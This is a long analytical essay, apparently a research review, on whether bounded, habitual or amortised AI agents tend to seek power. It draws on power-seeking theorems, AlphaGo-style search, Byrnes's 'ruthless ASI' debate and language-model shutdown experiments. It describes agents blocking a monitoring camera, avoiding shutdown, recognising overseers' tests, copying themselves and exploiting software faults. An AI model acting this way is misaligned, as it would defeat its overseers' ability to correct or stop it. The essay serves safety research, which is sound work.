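The table gives the chance that Pac-Man survives under several ways of choosing. A "satisficer" picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. A "Boltzmann", or noisily rational, agent usually picks the best outcome but sometimes makes mistakes. It chooses each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the outcome's worth. The last column is for an agent that thinks of two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and picks the better.

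| What dying is worth | Best choice | Noisily rational | Satisficer | Better of two random ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 44% |

The best-choice agent, the noisily rational agent and the agent with only two ideas all favour survival in four of the six versions and death in the other two. The satisficer favours survival in two versions and is indifferent in the other four. Even an agent that always picked the worst outcome would survive in four of the six.

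The general theorem rests on the same kind of counting. Let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes, here death, and $B$ the larger one, here the two fruits. Write $p(B\mid\theta)$ for the chance that the agent picks something from $B$ when its goal is $\theta$. Suppose that for every version of the goal that favours $A$, there are $n$ ways of swapping the values of outcomes that make the agent favour $B$ instead, and that these swaps never produce the same version twice. Then, among all the versions of any goal,

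$$\#\{\theta: p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\times\#\{\theta: p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\}$$

In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, because one can swap the value of dying with the value of either the cherry or the apple. The proof covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. It also covers an agent that considers any number of random ideas and picks the best, which is a simple model of limited search.

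This result shows that an agent can seek power without choosing perfectly, but it doesn't show that an agent can do so without foresight. Every agent in the table chooses among *outcomes* and then brings one about. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a car's steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that can reach any of the three outcomes must already know how to get there, whether through planning, practice or being shown. If its limited search finds ten ways to go on working quietly and only one way to gain power, the same kind of counting gives no reason to expect it to seek power.

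### The stubborn agent and the agent that cannot find the door

Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" agent that always goes left. Changing its goal doesn't change its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. A value-free habit is similar because it depends on what the agent has usually done in a situation, not on what it now wants.

But an agent can fall outside the theorem and still be unsafe. Pac-Man could also go right every time, whatever its goal, and an agent with a firm habit of gathering resources would likewise keep gathering them. If the agent's goal-directed choices favoured resources while that habit was forming, changing its goal earlier might have produced a different habit, so training as a whole can be retargetable even when the resulting agent is not.

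Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to agents trained on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects items. If an agent were rewarded for what was on the screen after 1,000 steps, most such goals would require it to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it.

An agent can follow such a goal only if its training lets it discover what is outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli compare two real learning methods. DQN, an early method for Atari games, explored this game so poorly that its agents never left that room. No choice of rewards for items would have changed that, so DQN was not retargetable in this respect. Go-Explore, which later solved the game, could probably find most of its contents.

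Turner and Tadepalli also imagine a method that can explore three more rooms, so it can find a sword there as well as the key in the first room. If its agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would send the agent out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli are reasoning about what the methods would do. They did not train agents with different rewards to test this.

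From this, Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. People want methods that can teach an agent whatever task they choose, and such methods are retargetable almost by definition. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents were not dangerous in this way because the agents could not learn such complex sequences of actions. They expected this protection to disappear as training improved, but presented that as speculation.

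The DQN example also supports the view that limits can prevent power-seeking. The DQN agents stayed in the first room because they could not find the way out, much as a limited search can fail to find a plan for gaining power. Once a method can find the exit reliably, this limit no longer protects against power-seeking, and the agent's behaviour depends on its goal.

What people can retarget also matters. Suppose only one of the five available actions, climbing down a ladder, would save the player's life. An agent that chose by assigning random values to the actions themselves would usually pick one of the other four and die. An agent that assigned values to later outcomes would usually climb down, because it needs to be alive to reach most of them. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying but less useful.

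### Do most versions of a goal matter?

The theorem concerns every version of a goal that could be made by swapping its values around, but real agents do not get their goals that way. Thorstad makes this objection to the earlier theorems of Turner and colleagues and expects much of it to apply to later ones. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but we can't infer from this how likely he was to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more versions that favour crime without making him more dangerous.

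Thorstad also describes a simple way to defeat the counting argument. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent can move around but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to go there. Defenders of the argument could accept this, which would give designers an easy solution to the problem, or they could reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another way of being switched off. Thorstad finds this reply plausible, but it gives up the idea that one can predict an agent's choice by counting states.

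Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also does not show that it would try to take over the world. Thorstad notes that the theorems show a tendency to keep options open, which does not establish a tendency to disempower humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off some options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems make almost no assumptions about designers, although designers will use judgement in choosing rewards. He also objects that such arguments treat AI as clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. He acknowledges that an agent could understand the reasons and still not care about them, but anyone who claims it wouldn't care would have to argue for that.

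These criticisms seem right about the limits of counting goals. Counting can show a tendency among *possible* goals, but predicting what a particular AI will do also requires knowing how training produces goals. The argument from cached values is less exposed to this objection because it doesn't assume random goals. It requires only that a resource has regularly come before reward, which could easily happen even with sensible designers. But it supports a weaker conclusion, that an agent may gather familiar resources more eagerly than its task requires.

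In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea of instrumental convergence but finds that it may predict little. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, including gambles between them. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can choose to do nothing, with much the same result as if it were dead.

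But most real choices involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one such agents will tend to prefer. The proof compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the rest at 1 in 12.

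| What the agent wants | Average worth if it rules one out | Average worth if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that protects against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the option with a better chance of the one good outcome. Ranking the two options by how much power they give therefore can't predict what both agents will choose.

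Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost anything could satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of such power than that of one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life. Even an AI with that chance might decline to pursue it if its prospects were already very good or the attempt required large sacrifices.

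Tarsney's results are for agents that maximise expected utility, so they do not apply directly to an agent that acts on cached values or rules of thumb. Such an agent would have the most practice with everyday gains, such as earning a little more money, where convergence is least predictive. Convergence is most predictive for near-absolute power, but the agent would have no cached value for that because it would never have experienced it. It would be drawn to such power only if it planned, or if it recognised the power as a larger amount of something it already valued.

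### Whether stored self-protection works against new threats

Omohundro argued in 2012 that the drives to protect oneself and gather resources apply to agents with limited computation "almost as strongly" as to fully rational ones. His evidence was that simple insects are expert at avoiding predators even though their actions are entirely pre-programmed.

He attributes the foresight to whatever shaped the agent, rather than to the agent. Evolution shapes animals to survive, and engineers shape machines to do a job. Either can produce a simple system that acts as well as its limits allow without knowing why its actions help. The example is convincing for the kinds of danger that shaped the system. A fly escapes a hand because its ancestors escaped similar threats, but it does nothing about a person who has gone out to buy fly spray.

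An AI with only stored responses could have the same weakness. In the MONA experiment, the agent learned to block a camera after many sessions in which the camera had ended its chances of reward. If its developers had replaced the camera with a timer, blocking the view would have achieved nothing, and the agent would have needed more sessions to learn a new response. An AI can't learn from being switched off permanently, although its training may include thousands of endings that it can learn from.

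A brain-like agent could go further than an insect because its learned values apply to thoughts. It might learn from many small frustrations that "someone is restricting what I can do" is bad, then recognise a new kind of off switch as another restriction. Looking a step or two ahead might be enough to find a way around it. The players of *Little Alchemy 2* similarly used general knowledge to judge combinations they had never tried, but only while they could recognise what they were combining.

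Stored values would help an agent much less against people who change their plans in response to its actions. An agent trying to keep control might have to accept a loss now, predict how its overseers would react, and wait months for a better opportunity. It could have practised parts of this, such as earning people's trust, but combining them for a new purpose would require planning.

A version of the devaluation test could help show whether an agent was relying on stored values or planning. An experimenter could tell the agent that money no longer buys anything, and could also introduce an off switch unlike any it had encountered. An agent that relied on stored values might ignore the switch, while a planner would respond to it if it expected being turned off to interfere with its goals.

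## What more thinking time and computing power change

Suppose someone moves a brain-like agent onto faster hardware and changes nothing else. The agent starts with the same goals, habits and discount factor, but can think more before it acts. Its habits and limited search might fade, since both save computation and it now has more computing power. Its short time horizon would remain because it doesn't save computation, although a faster agent might gain power soon enough to use it within that horizon.

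### When faster thinking leads to more planning

Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, an agent that earns 6 units of reward a minute should spend two seconds thinking only if it expects to gain more than 0.2 units. If it thinks ten times as fast, the threshold falls to 0.02 units. A well-practised agent that expects to gain 0.1 units from checking its habit would therefore act from habit at the original speed but plan at the faster one.

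But faster hardware may also let the agent earn faster. If it now earns 60 units a minute, it gives up 0.2 units by pausing for 0.2 seconds, the same amount as before.

| Time needed to think | Gain needed to justify planning, at 6 units a minute | Gain needed if earnings speed up equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 seconds | 0.002 | 0.2 |

Extra speed therefore leads to more planning only if thinking speeds up more than earning does. A program that answers routine questions might get faster at both and stay as habitual as before. An agent that runs a company spends much of its time waiting for replies and deliveries, and it can think during those waits with almost no loss of earnings. Gaining influence over people also involves a lot of waiting, so an agent in a position to do that would usually have time to think without losing much. With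 enough hardware, an agent could also plan on one machine while it kept earning on another.

More speed makes no difference to an agent that is certain its habit is best, because it expects to gain nothing by checking. An agent that plans by exhaustive search would look only slightly further ahead. If these were the only effects of more computing power, search would stay limited even after enormous increases.

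### Why more computation might make some agents safer

Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argues that extra computation has very different effects on two kinds of agent. A direct optimiser solves each problem afresh by search. An amortised optimiser learns from past solutions a rule that answers at once, which spreads the cost of learning over many later uses. For an agent choosing an action $a$ in a situation $s$, one can write the two calculations as

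$$\text{direct: }\;a^\star=\arg\max_a U(s,a)\qquad\qquad\text{amortised: }\;\phi^\star=\arg\min_\phi\sum_{(s,a)\in D}L\big(f_\phi(s),a\big)$$

$U$ is how much the agent values an action's results. $D$ is a collection of past situations and the actions that worked in them, $f_\phi$ is the learned rule, and $L$ measures how far the rule's actions are from those in $D$. The direct optimiser does its calculation every time it acts, while the amortised one does it during training and afterwards only applies the rule.

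With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser finds the best action, even if nobody has tried anything like it, while the amortised optimiser learns a perfect model of its data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computation to reach any level of skill, but an amortised player would have to see millions of games. Millidge also imagines asking a language model for a textbook from 2100. A model that had learned today's text perfectly would write what people today guess such a book might contain.

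Suppose that in some situation, one example in a thousand shows a person seizing power. A small network might estimate one in a hundred. More training would bring its estimate closer to one in a thousand, and it would stay there. A direct optimiser ignores how often others have done something. Once its search is long enough to find that seizing power has the highest value, it will seize power every time.

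Millidge concludes that more computation should make an amortised agent safer if the data give little weight to unsafe actions. The main danger would then be that the agent generalises badly to an unfamiliar situation. He thinks a general AI will most likely be a hybrid that is mainly amortised, because using stored answers takes much less computation and people seem to work this way too, but he says he is highly uncertain.

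The argument is sound if the data really are safe, although an agent will still sometimes take an action that is given "little weight". If it copies an action that appears once in every thousand decisions, it will take that action about ten times in 10,000. The source of the data matters more than these rare actions. Examples of human behaviour are mostly ordinary, but in reinforcement learning the agent learns from its own successes. If gathering resources has regularly led to success, an agent that models that experience better will gather resources more reliably.

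### How a search becomes a habit

In a hybrid, the stored rule and the search can also improve each other. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, shows how. Its neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. The program can simply play the most probable move, or it can first run a tree search, which follows one line of play after another. At each position along a line, the search picks the move with the highest score. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses this version of the score for chess:

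$$Q(s,a)+1.5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result the search has found after that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P$ is the probability the network gives the move, $N(s)$ is how many times the search has visited the position, and $N(s,a)$ is how many times it has tried the move. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried.

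For example, after 100 visits the search may have tried the move the network rates most probable (0.6) 80 times, with an average result of 0.1, and a much less probable move (0.05) twice, with an average result of 0.2. The first move now scores 0.21 and the second 0.45, so the search tries the second move next.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how training stores such discoveries. The program plays against itself, following 1,600 lines of play before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It records the share of the search that each move received, $\pi_a$, and who won the game, $z$. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities $p_a$ and its prediction of the winner $v$ to reduce

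$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second as its probabilities get closer to the results of the search. If a search spends 60% of its effort on a move that the network had rated at 5%, training pushes the network's probability towards 60%. In similar positions, the network may then choose that move without searching at all, and a new search can concentrate on what comes after it.

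Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round of training improved the program only slightly. But after three days, the program had gone from playing random moves to winning 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, compared with 3,055 for its network alone. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four, so search still added a great deal. But the network alone came close to the 3,144 that the program that beat the European champion in 2015 reached with search. Training had turned moves that once required a search into something much like a habit.

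Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between human experts. This network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. The network trained on human games stayed close to human play, as Millidge would expect. The self-taught network also modelled its data, but those data came from its own searches and changed with every round. It eventually preferred corner sequences that no human player had known.

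Millidge's reason for expecting safety therefore applies to a hybrid only while people control what it learns from. An agent that learns from its own searches can move far from its original behaviour, even if each search is brief.

Developers could break the loop by freezing the network, so that anything the agent discovered during a search would be lost when the search ended. But the agent would then stop learning from its work, a serious drawback for an AI meant to run a company for years.

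In the discussion beneath *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes makes a related argument about language models. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and finding that they have developed new sciences when it opens. The models would have to learn from their own ideas, and something would have to select which ideas were worth keeping. What they had learned from people would make up a shrinking share of their knowledge, until whatever selected the ideas had shaped nearly all of it. He doubts that language models could do this at all. Another participant replied that people also learn from chasing subgoals, but tend to notice when the results conflict with what they care about. An AI might correct itself in the same way if it still cared about its original values when the conflict arose.

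### How much extra search is worth

Training can replace a lot of search. IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess mainly by brute force, evaluated more than 100 million positions a second. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo evaluated far fewer in Go, a more complex game, because its networks had learned which moves were worth considering.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search can be replaced by training in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards of different sizes, then varied how much they searched. On the largest board, ten times as much training let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, and this pattern held until the agent did no search at all. This surprised Jones, who had expected improving play through search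 to take much less computation than improving it through training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet.

Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. The odds are the same if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. A player with ten times as many draws would win ten times out of eleven, which corresponds to a gap of 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure for comparison because it is what an agent would gain from extra independent attempts alone. In Hex, each tenfold increase in training computation added slightly more, about 500 points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar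 scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

More recent measurements show how the value of search changes as an agent searches more. Braun trained a small chess network from scratch for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The program played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a strong conventional chess program, with a limit on how many positions Stockfish could examine.

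| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way, but the first few hundred searches clearly matter far more than the last 90,000. The last two increases add much less than the 400-point yardstick. Some of this slowdown may come from chess itself, since more than half the games in the final match were draws and extra thought can't win a drawn position against good play. The top of the table is the relevant part for an agent that now acts mostly from habit, because a little planning could improve its results a great deal.

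A network can also play well with no search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe chess networks that reach master strength by imitating a program that searches. Their exact strength is uncertain, since one such network was rated 2,895 against people in fast online games but only 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs. These networks may not be purely amortised. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argue that one of them has learned to look ahead internally. Millidge had suggested that training an amortised system might produce a direct optimiser inside it, but he thought a network with a fixed number of steps per answer could not easily contain a powerful one.

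Miłosz and colleagues trained one of these networks further by letting it play itself without search. In about 2,000 steps, its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The improvement came from puzzles where the network had already ranked the winning move second or third. The network did not learn to solve any puzzle where it had originally given the solution a probability below about 5%. In this kind of training, the network learns only from moves it plays, so it has little chance to learn that a move it hardly ever plays is good. The result supports Millidge's view that an amortised agent stays near its past behaviour, at least over a short period of training.

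A search can reach much less likely moves, but at a steep cost. Suppose a move looks worse than the favourite by 0.3. Under the scoring formula above, and ignoring the small bonus that the favourite still receives, the search will first try it when

$$1.5\,P\sqrt{N}>0.3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N>\left(\frac{0.2}{P}\right)^2$$

| Network's probability for the move | Visits before the search first tries it |
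|---|---|
| 5% | 16 |
| 1% | 400 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 |
| 0.01% | 4,000,000 |

A move that is a tenth as likely takes a hundred times as much search to reach. At a probability of one in a million, the search would need 40 billion visits, whereas an agent proposing plans at random would probably find a one-in-a-million plan within a few million tries. Learned guesses therefore make a search much better at finding familiar kinds of good moves but can make it worse at finding strange ones. Extra computation may take a long time to reach the idea of seizing power if that idea is strange to the agent, but an agent that has learned that money and influence are usually worth having will consider them almost at once.

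Designers who want a program to discover unfamiliar strategies make it explore deliberately rather than relying on search alone. During self-play, Braun adds random noise to the network's probabilities and starts many games from unusual positions. One lucky discovery can be enough for the program to learn a new strategy, because training can then raise the move's probability in every later search.

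Board games are also especially well suited to search, because the program knows the rules exactly and every finished game has a clear result. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which analyses a simplified mathematical model, finds that computation spent on the problem at hand beats further training when the agent can score its options reliably and the task is easy. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Millidge likewise notes that search has worked less well in settings with many possible actions, a large element of chance or hidden information. Gaining power over people involves all three. An agent that misjudged how people would react could search for longer and only become more confident in a bad plan, so it would need a better model of people as well as more time.

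### Whether morality is a way of saving thought

Even if more computation removes some of these limits, an agent might still behave well for another reason. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* compares a perfect consequentialist to an infinitely powerful laser, since both are easy to describe mathematically but very hard to build. The commenter argues that ruthless calculation works well for a mind without limits, but that evolution produced something more like human morality, which must have worked better with limited data and computation. The commenter accepts that human morality also depends on culture and the particular conditions in which people evolved, and that a self-improving AI might remove whatever had kept it from being ruthless.

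Byrnes replied that he wasn't predicting a perfect optimiser, which is impossible with limited computation. He uses "ruthless" to mean that an agent doesn't care about other people except where they affect its goals. Such an agent can still make plenty of mistakes. He adds in a later essay, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, that it can also have inconsistent preferences or want many different things.

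Byrnes also reads the evolutionary evidence differently. He thinks the social instincts that make people mostly kind come from an unusual reward function, which a learning algorithm can't discover because the function is part of the algorithm. Evolution could try a vast number of variations over many lifetimes, but AI developers can't afford millions of large training runs, so they write the reward function themselves. Byrnes also notes that some sociopaths are intelligent and competent, which he takes as evidence that ability doesn't depend on kindness.

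Sociopaths are good evidence that a mind with roughly human limits can do without ordinary moral feelings. They may not do as well as other people on average, so morality might still be an efficient strategy for most minds. But that would be an uncertain protection against an agent with more computing power. Suppose an agent makes many small deals and could check each one for a profitable lie. If checking takes effort worth 1 unit per deal and the lies gain it 0.5 units per deal on average, it does better to be honest without checking. If checking takes only a tenth of that effort, the agent comes out 0.4 units ahead per deal by looking for chances to lie. An agent that minds lying more than it values the gain would stay honest in both cases.

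Another commenter said that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would fail badly, because people are good at reading each other and maintaining two stories takes effort. Byrnes thinks the effort is emotional, since people easily follow both the plot of a television show and the lives of its actors, and a sociopath would not find lying draining. If some of the effort comes from keeping track of the stories, extra computation would reduce it. The commenter's stronger point is that an AI's overseers can watch everything it does, examine its internal workings and rerun the same situation with changes. Byrnes expects a capable AI to recognise many such tests, but more computing power would also help the overseers.

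### Whether an agent can think widely about only one thing

The commenter also argues that an AI can be very capable at a task without considering anything outside it. Deep Blue gave no weight to human welfare, but it never tried to blackmail an opponent or bribe a judge, because it searched only over chess moves. The commenter expects that someone could likewise build an AI that is superhuman at trading shares and considers only the stock market.

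Byrnes agrees that such narrow systems are possible, but he doesn't think they solve the problem, because sooner or later people will build AIs that can found and run companies or invent new sciences. His argument implies that an agent too limited to think of seizing power would also be too limited for that work. That follows if the limit applies to all of the agent's thinking, but not if the agent can search widely within its task and hardly at all outside it.

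Deep Blue shows that a system's limits can hold as its computing power grows. Like any ordinary chess program, it could represent nothing but chess in its search, so more computation would only have made it play better chess.

A boundary can also be wider than its designers think. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes retells how a student used simulated evolution to produce programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program evolved to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. The program had no representation of computers, but the simulated evolution could exploit software faults because it tested candidates by running them against real software. A search that tested moves only inside a correct model of the game would not have found this trick. Byrnes adds that such programs are harmless and that their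 designers can fix each fault as it turns up.

Running a company sets far weaker natural limits on an AI's search. The AI has to write to people, sign contracts and move money, so its actions reach well beyond any single market. It has to predict what customers, rivals, regulators and owners will do. It also has to consider how the company might run out of money or lose control of its assets, and how to prevent that. The job already includes nearly everything the AI would need to seek power. One could forbid it to consider its own shutdown, but it would still understand the same problem when a supplier faced being shut down.

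An agent's learned guesses could still make some plans unlikely to come up. It might have practised pricing and hiring for years and give bribery a probability of 0.01%, so only a very long search would reach it. This limit weakens with more computation. A hundred times as much search brings in ideas ten times less likely, and if one of them works, training can make it a standard option. A rule that forbids certain plans would not weaken in this way, but applying it would require recognising a bribe that looked like a consultancy fee.

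Some scientific work is more promising. An AI that looks for mathematical proofs can use formal statements as its options and a proof checker to evaluate them, and it needs no model of people. It could search very widely and find results nobody had imagined without ever representing its own off switch, though its designers would still have to make sure it couldn't exploit faults in the checker. An AI that founded a new experimental science would be harder to confine, because someone has to choose which questions matter, obtain equipment and persuade others to cooperate. People could do those parts and leave the AI a series of narrow problems, but progress would then depend on how quickly people could pose the problems and understand the answers.

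## What experiments on language models show about reasoning and power-seeking

Chess and Go programs show what extra thinking does for an agent with a fixed set of legal moves, whereas language models can answer questions about almost anything, including being switched off. Many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can make that chain longer or shorter, which changes the model's test-time compute, the amount of computation it uses to answer a question.

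The results of these experiments may not apply to brain-like agents. A brain-like agent chooses actions by judging their consequences, while Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people.

### Whether language models resemble a brain-like agent

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning. In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says he uses "imitation" to mean pretraining. He grants that pretraining's dominance isn't obvious, but cites several papers that play down what reinforcement learning adds.

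Below the essay, Byrnes gives the example of Joe, who spends a month learning a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he was before or after that month, but can't imitate Joe's learning process well enough to master an unrelated subject the same way.

Papers about older models may soon be out of date if reinforcement learning keeps growing as a share of training, as one commenter expects. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to reinforcement learning. For example, the developer of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 said that it had the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training with a great deal of reinforcement learning, according to *实测GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article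 on the technology site 钛媒体.

This shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model without any new pretraining. It does not show that reinforcement learning supplies most of the model's ability, which may come from the earlier pretraining.

Byrnes thinks only consequentialist search could take language models far beyond human knowledge, and that it would make them as ruthless as he expects brain-like agents to be. The commenter suggests that such models might keep human-like goals because they began by imitating people. On either view, we should learn more about brain-like agents from models trained with more reinforcement learning. When a model trained mostly by imitation produces objections to being switched off, it may only be repeating how people write about death.

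The experiments also measure different things. Suppose a model that runs a company's servers learns that someone will switch it off tonight. It may write that it would rather keep running, work out that it could copy itself to another machine, or make the copy. A model can state a wish to survive without having a plan, and one that finds a way to survive may report it to its developers instead of using it. A model could also copy itself as part of a routine backup, without reasoning about survival.

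### What longer reasoning does to statements about shutdown

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine models human-written multiple-choice questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. In one question, the model's developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which has to say whether it is okay with that. They varied how long the models reasoned by adding phrases such as "think harder" to the prompt and setting a limit on the number of tokens, or pieces of words. They ran each setting three times.

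The table shows how often three of the models chose the answer that expressed no wish to survive.

| Model | With the least reasoning | With the most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 71–72% | about 71–72% |

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to flatly deny having a sense of self-preservation. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it acknowledged a preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms, such as whether a failing system was worth keeping. With up to 16,384 tokens, it wrote about "a deep reluctance" to stop and often questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

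The flat denial resembles a stored response that changes when the model reasons for longer. Sonnet 4 did mention wanting to go on helping users, but longer reasoning mostly brought more emotional language and introspection. That doesn't look much like a planner discovering that it must survive to reach its goals, since such a planner would presumably say more about those goals as it reasoned further. Imitation of human writing could explain the emotional language and introspection at least as well as instrumental convergence.

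The consistent decline with longer reasoning also appeared in only one model, Sonnet 4, and on only one of the 15 sets of safety questions, the one on survival. Several models gave less safe answers about accepting changes to their training once they reasoned at all, but longer reasoning made little further difference. Gema and colleagues chose the survival questions for closer study because the trend there was clear. Since they tested so many combinations of models and questions, one clear trend is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

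None of these questions gave the models a chance to prevent a shutdown, so the experiment measured only what they said about it.

### When more thinking reinforces a familiar answer

Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning helps a model abandon an unsuitable approach. They told models, for example, that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with long reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length and the question contained five distractions, its accuracy was about 70% for its shortest attempts and 30% for its longest. The models tended to try to use every piece of information.

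Some questions imitated famous puzzles. In one, the researchers described a room of $n$ people with a 50.7% chance that at least two shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but the models often recognised the "birthday paradox" and started on a complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because it no longer recognised the puzzle.

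The familiar wording triggers a standard method, and the model uses its extra time to carry it out, as if a habit controlled how it thinks. A brain-like agent with learned habits of thought might likewise work through a conventional business plan in great detail without ever considering a bribe.

Feedback can correct this. In another test, models predicted students' grades from details of their lifestyles. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. When it was first shown the details and real grades of 16 students, it kept relying on hours of study however long it reasoned. An agent that runs a company would get such feedback constantly.

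The researchers designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail, and models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant lines of thought and the system can judge them reliably. Length itself doesn't improve reasoning, and without those conditions extra computation may only amplify a mistake.

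### How long a task models can complete

To gain power, an agent would have to carry out a long plan as well as think of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. It calls this the model's "time horizon", which is separate from how far ahead the model cares about. An AI that cares only about today could complete a task that takes a person a month.

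METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has a model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that one can write as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is 50%, and $h$ is the figure METR usually reports.

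*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this figure at about 110 minutes for o3. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the Opus 4.6 figure could plausibly have been anything from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and in May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

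In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

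Published growth rates differ widely, partly because they cover different periods. The first row below comes from the 2025 paper and the others from METR (2026), which compared its original tasks with a revised set.

| Period and tasks | Time for task length to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
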